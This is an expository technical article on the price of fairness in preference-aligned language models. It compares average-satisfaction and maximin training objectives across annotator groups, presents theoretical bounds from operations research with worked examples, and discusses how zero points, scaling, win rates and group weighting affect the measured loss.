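# The Price of Fairness in Aligned Language Models: Average Satisfaction Against the Worst-Off Group

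## What is given up when a model is trained for its worst-off group?

The price of fairness is the fraction of the best possible average benefit that is lost when a decision-maker prioritises the worst-off instead of maximising the average. The term comes from operations research, the mathematical study of how to allocate resources. It applies to language models because developers train them on people's judgements of their responses, and people disagree about what a good response is. Some want a long explanation, while others want two lines. If a developer aims for the highest average satisfaction, a small group with unusual tastes may get very little. The developer can instead do as well as possible by whichever group fares worst, but average satisfaction may then fall.

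### How developers train a model on preferences

Developers first pretrain a language model on a very large body of text, adjusting its parameters until it predicts each next token (a word or part of a word) well. The resulting model contains plenty of knowledge but does not reliably answer questions. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives an example from the base version of Llama 3.1 405B. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model produced the right name and then continued with text about the governor of Florida, a gambling law and the calendar for 2009. Supervised fine-tuning fixes most of this problem by training the model to imitate demonstrations of good responses.

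Preference training usually comes next. It teaches the model which answers people prefer among those it can already give. In current practice it is used alongside supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a newer method in which a program checks whether the maths is right or the code runs. Taste has little effect on such checks but a large effect on preference training, which is why one group's gain can become another group's loss there.

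The training data consists of comparisons, in which an annotator sees a prompt and two responses and marks the better one. Comparisons are used because, as Lambert explains, telling a good answer from a bad one is much easier than writing a good one. Some interfaces offer a scale from "much better" to "much worse", but developers commonly reduce the rating to a choice between the two responses before training on it. The chosen response may be wrong, since the annotator only has to judge it better than the other one.

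It matters a good deal who chooses between a model's responses. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the data collection for InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that set the pattern for later assistants. The team hired about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who agreed with one another about 73% of the time. To save money, the team had most comparisons labelled by one contractor each, so the data usually don't show whether another contractor would have chosen differently. Outsiders can seldom inspect such data for newer models. As of 2026, Lambert knew of no open model whose developers had released all their human preference data along with the method of collecting it, and many teams now use AI judgements instead.

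To turn choices into something a computer can optimise, developers assume that each response has a hidden score, its reward, and that the gap between two rewards fixes how often people prefer one response to the other. The usual form of this assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, which dates from 1952:

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)=\frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)}+e^{r(x,y_2)}}=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big)$$

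Here $x$ is the prompt, $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the responses, $r$ is the reward and $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. If the rewards are equal, people split evenly. With a gap of one point, 73% of choices go to the better response, and with a gap of two points, 88% do. The predicted choices depend only on the gap, so adding ten points to every response to a prompt does not change them, and comparisons alone cannot determine where zero lies. This does not harm training, but it makes a loss of reward hard to state as a percentage, because the percentage depends on where zero is.

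The next step is to fit a reward model. This is usually a copy of the language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. For each comparison, with $y_w$ the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one, developers minimise

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

which pushes the score of the chosen response above the score of the rejected one. Once trained, the reward model can score any response to any prompt, including responses that no annotator has ever seen.

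Developers then train the language model itself to produce responses that score well. They write the model as a policy $\pi$, a rule that assigns a probability to every possible response, and solve

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

The first term is the average reward of the model's responses. The second is the KL penalty, which grows as the policy moves away from the reference model $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, normally the model after supervised fine-tuning. The penalty is named after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another, and $\beta$ sets its strength. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only for responses like those it was trained on, so a policy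 that moves too far from the reference model can produce text that scores highly but reads badly. The penalty also stops the policy from collapsing onto a single high-scoring answer. The standard algorithm for this step, proximal policy optimization (PPO), samples responses, scores them and changes the policy a little at a time. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

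This optimisation problem has an exact solution on paper:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

The best policy multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by a factor that grows with the response's reward, and grows faster when $\beta$ is small. If the reference model gives two responses equal probability and their rewards differ by one point, the best policy makes the higher-reward response about 7 times as likely as the other at $\beta=0.5$, and about 22,000 times as likely at $\beta=0.1$. In practice nobody can compute this policy directly, because the $\propto$ sign leaves out a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one, and computing that constant requires a sum over every possible response.

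Rafailov and colleagues noticed that the constant need not matter. Turn the solution around and it expresses the reward in terms of the policy: the reward of a response equals $\beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ plus a term that depends on the prompt alone. The Bradley-Terry model uses only the gap between two responses to the same prompt, so this extra term cancels. What remains is a loss that developers can minimise on the comparisons themselves:

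$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs no separate reward model and no sampling of responses during training, which makes it much simpler to run. But it still assumes that one reward function accounts for everybody's choices.

### Two objectives

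Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey of the field, note that the standard model treats all annotators as sharing the same preference mechanism. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024) show in *MaxMin-RLHF* that when groups differ, a reward model fitted to their pooled comparisons estimates an average of their preference probabilities, weighted by each group's share of the data. Pooling the data produces this average even if nobody chose it.

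The alternative is to make the choice in the open. Suppose that the population falls into groups, and that the members of group $u$ share a reward function $r_u$. This is a simplification, as members of any real group differ too. Write $U_u(\pi)$ for the utility of group $u$, meaning the average of $r_u$ over the responses that policy $\pi$ gives, and $w_u$ for the group's share of the population. The average objective, also called utilitarian, is then

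$$\max_{\pi}\;\sum_u w_u\,U_u(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

and the maximin objective, also called egalitarian or max-min, is

$$\max_{\pi}\;\min_u\,U_u(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big)$$

Chakraborty and colleagues take the maximin formula from the egalitarian rule in social choice theory, the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. The formula drops the weights $w_u$, so the worst-off group counts the same whether it makes up 3% or 97% of the population. Maximin does not require equality, since it allows a better-off group to gain if the worst-off group loses nothing.

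### The price, with an example

Let $W(\pi)=\sum_u w_u U_u(\pi)$ be the average utility under a policy. Let $W_{\mathrm{best}}$ be the highest average that any feasible policy can reach, and $W_{\mathrm{fair}}$ the average under the maximin policy. Then

$$\text{price of fairness}=\frac{W_{\mathrm{best}}-W_{\mathrm{fair}}}{W_{\mathrm{best}}}$$

A price of fairness of 10% means that the maximin policy achieves 90% of the highest possible average satisfaction. The price does not account for the worst-group gain, which is how much better the worst-off group fares under maximin than under the average objective.

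A small example, which omits the KL penalty for simplicity, shows how the two objectives behave. One group, 70% of the population, likes long, detailed answers, and the other 30% likes short ones. Response A is long and gives the groups utilities of 1 and 0. Response B is short and gives them 0 and 1. Response C opens with a summary, puts the detail underneath, and gives both groups the same utility $c$, between 0 and 1. The population average is 0.7 for A, 0.3 for B and $c$ for C.

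The price of fairness now depends on how good the compromise is. If $c$ is 0.8, C has both the highest average and the best result for the worst-off group, so the price is zero. If $c$ is 0.6, A again has the highest average, but it leaves the smaller group with nothing. C is still the best option under maximin, and choosing it lowers the average from 0.7 to 0.6, a price of 14.3%.

Without C, the maximin policy chooses randomly between A and B, giving each half the time, which is possible because a language model does not have to give the same response every time. Each group gets the response it likes on half of its prompts, for a utility of 0.5, and the price of fairness is 0.2 divided by 0.7, or 28.6%.

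| Compromise | Average objective | Maximin objective | Price of fairness | Worst-group gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $c=0.8$ | C: average 0.8, worst group 0.8 | C: average 0.8, worst group 0.8 | 0% | 0 |
| $c=0.6$ | A: average 0.7, worst group 0 | C: average 0.6, worst group 0.6 | 14.3% | 0.6 |
| None | A: average 0.7, worst group 0 | A and B evenly: average 0.5, worst group 0.5 | 28.6% | 0.5 |

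With these two groups, the price of fairness cannot exceed 28.6%, because a compromise worth less than 0.5 is worse for both groups than the even mixture, so the maximin policy would not use it. Operations researchers have proved more general upper bounds. With no compromise available, the price is twice what it is at $c=0.6$, and the smaller group gains less.

The price of fairness depends on how the groups are weighted, so the weights deserve some scrutiny. If each group counts equally instead of in proportion to its size, A scores only 0.5 on average. At $c=0.6$ the compromise then scores highest under both objectives and the price is zero, even though the responses and people's satisfaction with them haven't changed.

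A reward model trained on pooled comparisons does not always rank responses by their average utility. At $c=0.8$, C has the best average, but suppose that annotators always pick the response with the higher utility for their own group. The larger group casts 70% of the votes and prefers A to both B and C, even though its utility from C is 0.8, close to the 1 it gets from A. The pooled reward model therefore ranks A first, and a policy trained on it gives the smaller group nothing. The average objective would have chosen C because it takes into account how strongly each group prefers a response, which the comparisons don't record when annotators are perfectly consistent. Chakraborty and colleagues nevertheless use pooled training as the point of comparison in their experiments, which makes it harder to infer a price of fairness from their results.

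### Why people disagree about paying it

The choice between A and C is open to dispute at $c=0.6$, though not at $c=0.8$. Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis (2012), in *On the Efficiency-Fairness Trade-off*, concede that the "right" objective for dividing resources can be a nebulous notion. A defender of the average can say that moving from A to C takes 0.4 from each member of a group of 70 to give 0.6 to each member of a group of 30, so total satisfaction falls. The average also counts every person equally, whereas maximin lets a very small group determine what everyone else receives. A defender of maximin can reply that the smaller group gets nothing under A, and that the satisfaction of the other 70% does not compensate them. The group's size may also be accidental if the weights come from annotation data, which reflect whom a company happened to hire. Ouyang and colleagues held that no system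 can match everyone's preferences at once. They also doubted that the average labeller is always the right target, and suggested giving more weight to labellers from a minority group when a text disproportionately affects that group.

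## How large can the loss be in theory?

With two groups that count equally, the price of fairness cannot exceed 11.1%, however much the groups disagree. With five groups it can reach 44.4%. *The Price of Fairness* (Bertsimas, Farias and Trichakis, 2011) proves these limits under a few conditions. The paper concerns scarce resources in general, and its motivating example is air traffic. When bad weather disrupts the flight schedule, the US Federal Aviation Administration has to decide which planes wait. Researchers had worked out schedules that would minimise the total cost of delay, but most of their proposals were not implemented, apparently because some airlines would have been worse off.

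### The conditions and the bounds

Bertsimas and colleagues consider $n$ players and a central decision-maker who knows what each player wants and controls the outcome. For a language model, the players are the annotator groups and the decision-maker is the developer. The utility set $U$ contains every combination of group utilities that some feasible decision achieves. With two groups, $U$ is a region of the plane, with one group's utility on each axis.

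The theorem puts four conditions on this set. No utility may be negative. The set must be compact, which means that utilities are bounded and the set includes its own boundary. It must be convex, which means that every point on the straight line between two achievable points is also achievable. Every group must also have the same maximum achievable utility, which is what the group would get if the developer considered only that group. Rescaling then sets this maximum to 1 for every group. The efficient decision maximizes the sum of utilities, and therefore also their equal-weighted average.

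The fair decision in the paper is a slightly stricter form of maximin. After raising the lowest utility as far as possible, the decision-maker raises the second lowest, then the third lowest, and so on, which prevents waste. Bertsimas and colleagues also study proportional fairness, which generalises John Nash's 1950 solution to the two-person bargaining problem. Under this rule, the decision-maker maximises the product of the utilities or, equivalently, the sum of their logarithms. At the proportionally fair point, no change can bring percentage gains that add up to more than the percentage losses. The rule gives a group with little utility extra weight but not absolute priority.

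The price of fairness is then at most

$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\ \text{ for maximin,}\qquad 1-\frac{2\sqrt{n}-1}{n}\ \text{ for proportional fairness.}$$

Bertsimas and colleagues tabulate these bounds for up to five players. The last two rows below follow from the same formulas.

| Number of groups | Maximin | Proportional fairness |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.1% | 8.6% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 17.9% |
| 4 | 36.0% | 25.0% |
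| 5 | 44.4% | 30.6% |
| 10 | 66.9% | 46.8% |
| 20 | 81.9% | 60.3% |

For small $n$, a simple argument gives a much weaker limit than the theorem. Suppose the developer draws a group at random for each prompt and serves that group's favourite response. Every group then gets at least $1/n$ of its maximum. The maximin policy must give every group at least that much too, so its total is at least 1. The best total cannot exceed $n$, so the price is at most $1-1/n$, which is 50% for two groups and 80% for five. The theorem lowers these limits to 11.1% and 44.4%.

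### Why the maximin bound holds

The idea of the proof is that if no policy can serve all the groups well, the conflict between them must be severe enough to also limit the total satisfaction any policy can reach.

Let $\varphi$ be the highest utility that all groups can have at the same time. The maximin policy gives every group at least $\varphi$, so its total is at least $n\varphi$. The random draw described above shows that $\varphi$ is at least $1/n$.

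The next step is to find how large the best total can be for a given $\varphi$. The point at which every group has exactly $\varphi$ lies on the boundary of $U$, since otherwise every group could have a little more. At any boundary point of a convex set there is a supporting hyperplane, a flat surface that touches the set at that point and leaves the whole set on one side. With two groups it is a straight line. In symbols, there are weights $\gamma_1,\dots,\gamma_n$, none of them negative and together summing to 1, such that

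$$\gamma_1u_1+\gamma_2u_2+\dots+\gamma_nu_n\le\varphi\quad\text{for every point in } U.$$

In the inequality, each unit of utility for group $j$ adds $\gamma_j$ to a total that cannot exceed $\varphi$. Some policy gives group $j$ its maximum utility of 1, and that policy must satisfy the inequality, so $\gamma_j$ cannot be larger than $\varphi$.

To reach the highest total within this budget, a developer would serve the cheapest groups first, raising each one to 1 before going on to the next. Raising every group to 1 would cost 1 in all, because the weights sum to 1. The budget is only $\varphi$, so the developer has to forgo utility that would have cost $1-\varphi$. Each forgone unit would have cost $\varphi$ at most, so the developer forgoes at least $(1-\varphi)/\varphi$ units. The best total is therefore no more than

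$$n-\frac{1-\varphi}{\varphi}=n+1-\frac{1}{\varphi}.$$

Dividing the two totals gives

$$\frac{\text{maximin total}}{\text{best total}}\ \ge\ \frac{n\varphi}{n+1-1/\varphi}.$$

A low $\varphi$ reduces the maximin total, but it also reduces the best total. The right-hand side is smallest at $\varphi=2/(n+1)$, where it equals $4n/(n+1)^2$, and subtracting this from 1 gives the bound. The proof uses only the fact that every group gets at least $\varphi$, so the bound also covers the plain maximin objective, which does not optimize for the second-lowest group.

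For two groups, the worst value of $\varphi$ is 2/3, and two responses are enough to produce it. Suppose response A is worth 1 to the first group and 0.5 to the second, while response B is worth 0 to the first and 1 to the second. A developer who maximises the sum always serves A, for a total of 1.5. The maximin policy serves A two thirds of the time and B one third of the time. Each group then gets 2/3, so the total is 1.33 and the price of fairness is 11.1%. Compared with always serving A, the second group gains 0.17 and the first loses 0.33.

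The loss arises here because the groups want different things with different intensity. When B replaces A, the first group loses twice what the second gains. If A were worth nothing to the second group, the groups would be directly opposed, but the price of fairness would be zero because every mixture of A and B, including the even one, would have a total of 1. The price is also zero in a wider class of problems. Bertsimas and colleagues cite a result that when the utility set is a polymatroid, a particular kind of many-sided shape, every allocation that wastes nothing has the same total. They consider the condition too narrow to be of much practical use.

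### Problems that reach the bound

The maximin bound is tight, meaning that for every number of players $n$, some problem reaches it exactly. Bertsimas and colleagues show this for odd $n$ with a communication network of $k$ links in a row, each able to carry one unit of traffic. The players are $k$ short flows, each using a single link of its own, and $k-1$ long flows, each using all the links. A flow's utility is its transmission rate. Total utility is highest, at $k$, when every short flow gets a rate of 1 and the long flows get nothing, because each unit of traffic on a long flow displaces a unit of short-flow traffic on every link. Under maximin, every flow gets $1/k$, because each link has to carry one short flow and all $k-1$ long ones. With three links there are five flows, and the total falls from 3 to 5/3, a loss of 44.4%.

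Preferences over responses can have the same effect. Suppose response A fully satisfies three of five groups, while the fourth likes only B and the fifth likes only C. The average objective always chooses A, which leaves the last two groups with nothing. Maximin has to serve A, B and C equally often, so every group gets 1/3 and the price is again 44.4%. Proportional fairness would serve A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each. Total satisfaction would then be 2.2 instead of 3, a loss of 26.7%, but the last two groups would get only 0.2 each.

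The bound depends heavily on convexity. Bertsimas and colleagues give an example with two players in which the decision-maker must either give everything to one player, who then has utility 1 while the other has 0, or split the resources, which gives each player a small utility $\varepsilon$. The best total is 1 and the maximin total is $2\varepsilon$, so the price of fairness is $1-2\varepsilon$. This is 98% when $\varepsilon=0.01$ and approaches 100% as $\varepsilon$ shrinks. They mention power control in a mobile phone network with severe interference as a practical problem of this kind. If the decision-maker can instead toss a coin to decide who gets everything, each player has an expected utility of 0.5 and the price falls to zero.

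### A population split 90 to 10

Annotator groups are seldom the same size, and a developer who cares about average satisfaction across the population will want to count people instead of groups. The theory can handle this if we multiply each group's utility by the group's share of the population, because the scaled utilities then sum to the population-weighted average. In a population split 90 to 10, the larger group's scaled utility can reach 0.9 and the smaller group's only 0.1, so the maxima are no longer equal.

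Bertsimas and colleagues have a second theorem for this case. Writing $u_j^*$ for the maximum of player $j$, they show that the price of maximin is at most

$$1-\frac{4n}{(n+1)^2}\cdot\frac{\text{mean of the } u_j^*}{\text{largest } u_j^*}.$$

When the players' maximum utilities differ, the fair rule maximizes the lowest share of their own maximum that any player gets. Dividing a group's scaled utility by its scaled maximum cancels the group's size, so the rule still gives the same maximin policy as before, which protects the group whose members fare worst. Only the average has changed. For the 90:10 population, the mean of the maxima is 0.5 and the largest is 0.9, so the bound is $1-\tfrac{8}{9}\cdot\tfrac{0.5}{0.9}$, or 50.6%.

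Direct opposition between the groups produces a smaller loss than the 2011 bound allows. Suppose response A is worth 1 to each member of the larger group and 0 to everyone else, and response B is the reverse. Maximizing average satisfaction means always giving A, which yields an average of 0.9. The maximin policy gives A and B equally often and yields an average of 0.5, a loss of 44.4%. This is about six percentage points below the bound, so either some other pattern of preferences produces a larger loss or the bound is too loose.

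The bound is too loose, as Cao, Ding and Granot, in *Tight Bounds for The Price of Fairness*, make it possible to check. They derive a bound for every list of maximum utilities and prove that for each list some utility set reaches it. Their general formula has several cases, but for two groups it becomes quite simple. If $w$ is the larger group's share of the population, the price of maximin is at most

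$$\left(\frac{w}{2-w}\right)^2\ \text{ when } w\le\tfrac{2}{3},\qquad 1-\frac{1}{2w}\ \text{ when } w\ge\tfrac{2}{3}.$$

At $w=0.9$ this gives $1-1/1.8$, which is 44.4%. Direct opposition is therefore the worst that can happen in a 90:10 population.

| Larger group's share | 2011 bound | Tightened bound | Direct opposition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0% |
| 60% | 25.9% | 18.4% | 16.7% |
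| 70% | 36.5% | 28.6% | 28.6% |
| 90% | 50.6% | 44.4% | 44.4% |
| 99% | 55.1% | 49.5% | 49.5% |

The change at two thirds comes from two opposing effects of $b$, the value of the larger group's favourite response to each member of the smaller group. A higher $b$ raises the best average, which makes more room for a loss, but it also improves the maximin policy, which can then serve the popular response more often. When the groups are nearly equal in size, the loss is largest at a moderate $b$, which is 0.5 for an even split and 0.25 for 60:40. Once the larger group has more than two thirds of the population, the smaller group contributes so little to the average that the loss is largest when $b$ is zero. The 70:30 example in the previous section, where the price without a compromise was 28.6%, is such a case.

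The tightened bound stays below 50% for two groups and below $1-1/n$ for $n$ groups, which is the limit from the simple argument about drawing a group at random. It comes close to that limit when one group makes up nearly the whole population. Cao and colleagues find the same pattern in general, with the most severe worst case occurring when one player has a large maximum and all the others have very small ones. This is awkward for anyone who wants to protect small minorities, because a population-weighted average can fall furthest when there is a single large majority alongside several small groups. Suppose the 10% minority consists of two groups of 5%, and no two of the three groups like any of the same things. The maximin policy then serves each group a third of the time, and the average falls from 0.9 to 0.33, a loss of 63%.

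Proportional fairness does not reduce the worst-case loss at 90:10. Its tightened bound there is also 44.4%, because when the two groups' preferences are directly opposed, the product of their utilities is highest at an even mixture, whatever the groups' sizes. It has an advantage when the groups count equally. Cao and colleagues show that the 2011 bound for proportional fairness is exact only when $n$ is a perfect square, and that for two equally weighted players the true limit is 6.7% instead of 8.6%. In the example where maximin loses 11.1%, A is worth 1 to the first group and 0.5 to the second, while B is worth 0 and 1. The proportionally fair policy always serves A and loses nothing, because moving towards B would raise the second group's utility by no larger a percentage than it would lower the first group's.

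### The parallel results on fair division

Computer scientists who study fair division arrived at the price of fairness independently. *The efficiency of fair division*, by Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues, examines how much total welfare is lost when goods or chores, divisible or indivisible, must be divided fairly under each of three criteria. An allocation is proportional if each of $n$ people gets at least $1/n$ of what the whole is worth to that person. It is envy-free if nobody would rather have someone else's share, and equitable if everyone places the same value on their own share. Most of the paper's bounds on the loss are exact or correct up to a constant factor.

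This literature usually expresses the price as a ratio, the best total divided by the best fair total, so a price of 1 means no loss. For divisible goods and envy-freeness, the worst ratio grows in proportion to the square root of the number of people, $n$. The bound of Bertsimas and colleagues for proportional fairness, written as a ratio, is $n/(2\sqrt n-1)$. This is roughly $\sqrt n/2$ when $n$ is large, so it grows at the same rate. Their maximin bound is $(n+1)^2/(4n)$, or roughly $n/4$, which grows much faster.

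These results are harder to apply to a language model, because in fair division each person receives a separate share. A model that cannot tell its users apart gives all of them the same distribution of responses. Envy-freeness then holds automatically, so it does not protect a group that dislikes what everyone gets. Proportionality is more useful, and the random draw among the groups' favourite responses always achieves it. The theorems of Bertsimas and colleagues avoid the difficulty because they depend only on the utility set, so they apply whether the utilities come from separate shares or from a single response that everybody reads.

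### What carries over to language models

Convexity, the condition on which the bound most depends, holds for the expected rewards of a language model. A group's utility is

$$U_u(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\sum_y \pi(y\mid x)\,r_u(x,y)\Big],$$

in which each response's probability appears only as a multiplier of its reward. If a developer answers each prompt with policy $\pi_1$ with probability $\lambda$ and with policy $\pi_2$ otherwise, every group's expected utility is $\lambda U_u(\pi_1)+(1-\lambda)U_u(\pi_2)$. Varying $\lambda$ from 0 to 1 traces out the straight line between the two points. Bertsimas and colleagues give randomisation as one of the usual grounds for assuming convexity, especially when the resources are indivisible, and a response is indivisible in this sense because a user receives one or another. The set is compact as well if responses have a maximum length and rewards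 are finite.

The utilities in this argument are averages over many prompts. A group that gets its preferred response half the time has an expected utility of 0.5, but a person who asks a single question gets either the preferred response or the disliked one. Someone who objects to leaving this to chance will not consider the outcome fair, and the 11.1% bound does not hold unless the response is chosen at random.

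If a developer allows only policies within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model, the set of allowed policies is still convex and the theorem still applies. This is because a mixture's divergence from the reference model is never more than the weighted average of the divergences of its two parts, so any mixture of allowed policies is also allowed. The usual training objectives penalize divergence instead of limiting it. The average policy and the maximin policy can then end up at different distances from the reference model, which may explain some of the difference in their rewards. The bounds do not apply directly to such a pair.

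The convexity argument assumes the developer can choose any probabilities, but a real network has a limited number of parameters and can produce only some of them. Two networks of a given size may each serve one group very well, while no single network of that size can reproduce an even mixture of the two. The developer could restore convexity by keeping both networks and choosing between them at random, but would then have to store and run two models. Training also falls short of the best policy the network could represent. The theorem compares the true optimum under each objective, so a measured loss above the bound need not contradict it, because the maximin model may have been trained badly. Similarly, a poorly trained average model can make the measured loss too small, or even negative.

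The price can exceed 100% if utilities can be negative, because the maximin total can then fall below zero. Comparisons between responses can't rule this out, since they don't determine where zero lies on a reward scale. A separate condition is that all players have the same maximum utility. Cao and colleagues consider this harmless when utilities only represent preferences, because each player's utility can then be rescaled freely. They do not think it can be taken for granted when the units have their own meaning, as with years of life gained from a kidney transplant or hours of delay to an airline. Reward scores come from preferences, which suggests that rescaling is acceptable, but the maximin objective for language models compares the groups' raw rewards without rescaling them.

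This can make a very large difference. Suppose two groups count equally. Response A is worth 1 to the first group and 0 to the second. Response B is worth 0 to the first and 0.01 to the second, which is the most any response can give the second group. If the developer rescales each group's utility by its maximum, the maximin policy serves A and B equally often, and the total falls from 1 to 0.505, a loss of 49.5%. With raw rewards, the policy has to serve B about 99% of the time to give the groups equal utility. Each group then gets about 0.01, a loss of 98% from the best total. The set is convex here. The loss comes from comparing a group that is easy to please with one that is very hard to please, and the bounds of Bertsimas and colleagues don't cover it because their fair rule would have rescaled the utilities.

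Finally, $n$ is the number of groups, not the number of people. If a model's hundred million users fall into two groups, then $n=2$, and the low bounds in the first rows of the tables apply only if the members of each group share a reward function. Finer divisions quickly make the bounds less informative. If each of the roughly 40 contractors who labelled comparisons for InstructGPT counted as a separate group, the maximin bound would be 90.5%, which rules out very little.

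## How should the loss be measured in a language model?

Suppose a model trained for the highest average satisfaction has an average reward of 2.0, and a maximin model has an average of 1.8. The price of fairness is then 10%. Adding 10 points to every reward changes neither the models nor the annotators' choices, but it raises the averages to 12.0 and 11.8 and lowers the price to 1.7%.

The bounds in the previous section assume that the groups' utilities are known. An experimenter has to choose what counts as zero utility, how much weight each group gets and which model to compare with, and then needs enough test prompts to detect a difference. A poor choice on any of these can change the reported price of fairness by more than the true loss.

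### Where zero lies

The shift doesn't change the gap of 0.2 points, so a study could report the gap and leave out the percentage. That works for comparing averages, but maximin has a deeper problem. Comparison data don't determine the constant added to each group's rewards, and that constant can differ between groups. Suppose response A gives two equally large groups rewards of 3.2 and 1, while response B gives both groups 2. Maximin chooses B. If we add 5 to all of the second group's rewards, A gives 3.2 and 6 while B gives 2 and 7, so maximin chooses A. The average favours A by 0.1 in both cases. No amount of comparison data could show which set of rewards is right.

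Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove a general version of this in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*. They show that, under weak conditions, a rule that combines the groups' rewards for a response into one score must be a weighted sum plus a constant if it is to rank responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the data. They conclude that the average is the natural choice and that maximin is ruled out. This is right for raw rewards. But if each group's reward is measured from a fixed starting point, such as what the group gets from the reference model on the same prompt, the unknown constant in each group's reward cancels and maximin gives one answer. The proposition does not cover this case, because the score of a response then depends on the rewards of other responses too.

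Gain over the reference model is therefore an obvious remedy. It also has a plain meaning, namely what preference training did for a group. Suppose that the reference model's average reward in the opening example is 1.5, that every response improves on it by the same amount, and that a judge chooses according to the Bradley-Terry model. The same two models then produce four different prices:

| Measure | Average model | Maximin model | Loss | Price |
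|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw reward | 2.0 | 1.8 | 0.2 | 10% |
| Raw reward plus 10 | 12.0 | 11.8 | 0.2 | 1.7% |
| Gain over the reference model | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 40% |
| Win rate against the reference model | 62.2% | 57.4% | 4.8 points | 7.7% |

The 40% measures only how much of the benefit of preference training maximin gives up, so it depends on how good the reference model was. If the reference model had scored 0, the same drop in satisfaction would be a 10% loss. A group can also end up worse off than under the reference model. Its gain is then negative, and the bounds of Bertsimas and colleagues no longer apply.

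Subtracting the reference reward gives the groups a common zero but not a common scale. Bradley-Terry rewards combine how much people care with how consistently they choose. Suppose two groups care equally about the difference between two responses. Careful annotators in the first group pick the better response 98% of the time, which gives a reward gap of 4 points. Hurried annotators in the second pick it 73% of the time, which gives a gap of 1 point. Averaging these rewards gives the first group four times as much influence because its annotators answered more carefully.

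### Share of each group's own maximum

Dividing a group's gain by the largest gain any policy could give that group fixes both the zero and the scale. The theorems on the price of fairness use this kind of rescaling. It requires an extra training run for each group, to find out how well a model can serve that group alone. If such a run goes badly, the estimated maximum is too low and the group looks better served than it is. When a group can gain very little from any policy, the share is a ratio of two small, noisy numbers.

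Rescaling each group's gain as a share of its largest possible gain can reverse the result. Suppose that the largest possible gain is 2.0 for one group and 0.5 for another. An average model gives them gains of 2.0 and 0.1, and a maximin model trained on shares gives them 1.4 and 0.35. The mean gain falls from 1.05 to 0.875, a loss of 16.7%. But the shares are 100% and 20% under the average model and 70% each under maximin, so the mean share rises from 60% to 70%. This apparent surplus from fairness arises because the average model was trained on unscaled gains. A model trained to maximise the mean share would also reach at least 70%. The gains therefore have to be rescaled before training, and in the same way for both objectives.

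Chakraborty and colleagues use a related measure in their theory, the "alignment gap", which is the difference between what a group would get from a policy trained for it alone and what it gets from the pooled policy. This difference doesn't require a zero point, but it still depends on the scale.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, measure the loss as a ratio rather than a difference. They divide the average utility a group would get from its own best fixed policy by the average utility it actually gets, so 1 means no shortfall. One of their experiments avoids the problem of the missing zero by using ratings from the Great American Coffee Taste Test, in which 3,369 people rated the same four coffees. Brodkey and colleagues trained the learning algorithms on one simulated comparison per person, then scored the resulting policies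 with the ratings of people held out from training.

A policy trained on the whole population left the worst-off of six groups with a ratio of 1.28, so that group got a little under 80% of what it could have had. Serving the four coffees at random gave a ratio of 1.12. Training had raised average satisfaction across the population but lowered it for several groups, which the average alone would not have shown. However, few preference datasets for language models contain ratings on a common scale, and people may use the same scale differently.

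### Win rates

A win rate has a fixed range and doesn't depend on where the reward scale puts zero, because the judge compares two responses to the same prompt. But the same loss in win rate can be expressed in several ways. If the average model wins 60% of the time against a fixed opponent and the maximin model wins 57%, the loss is 3 percentage points, 5% of the average model's win rate, or 30% of its lead over an even split. Percentage points are the safest unit because they don't require choosing a denominator.

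Even when the loss is measured in percentage points of win rate, its size depends on the opponent. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a response whose reward is 4 points higher than its opponent's wins 98.2% of the time. Losing one point of reward lowers that to 95.3%, a drop of 2.9 percentage points. If the response starts only one point ahead, the same loss lowers its win rate from 73.1% to 50%, a drop of 23.1 percentage points. A substantial loss of reward can therefore look negligible in a study that uses a weak opponent.

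### Whose average?

In a population split 90 to 10, suppose the average model has a win rate of 70% with the larger group and 40% with the smaller one, while the maximin model has 65% and 60%. Switching to the maximin model raises the average from 55% to 62.5% if each group counts equally, but lowers it from 67% to 64.5% if each person counts equally. Papers comparing the same two models could therefore report either that fairness raised average satisfaction by 7.5 points or that it lowered it by 2.5 points.

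The smaller group gains 20 points here and the larger one loses 5, so the two effects cancel out when the smaller group makes up 20% of the population. Readers need every group's score, not just the average, to redo this calculation with other weights. The maximin model also scores higher than the average model under equal weights, so the average model did not maximise the equal-weighted average. Comparing the two models can therefore give a price of fairness for the population-weighted average at most.

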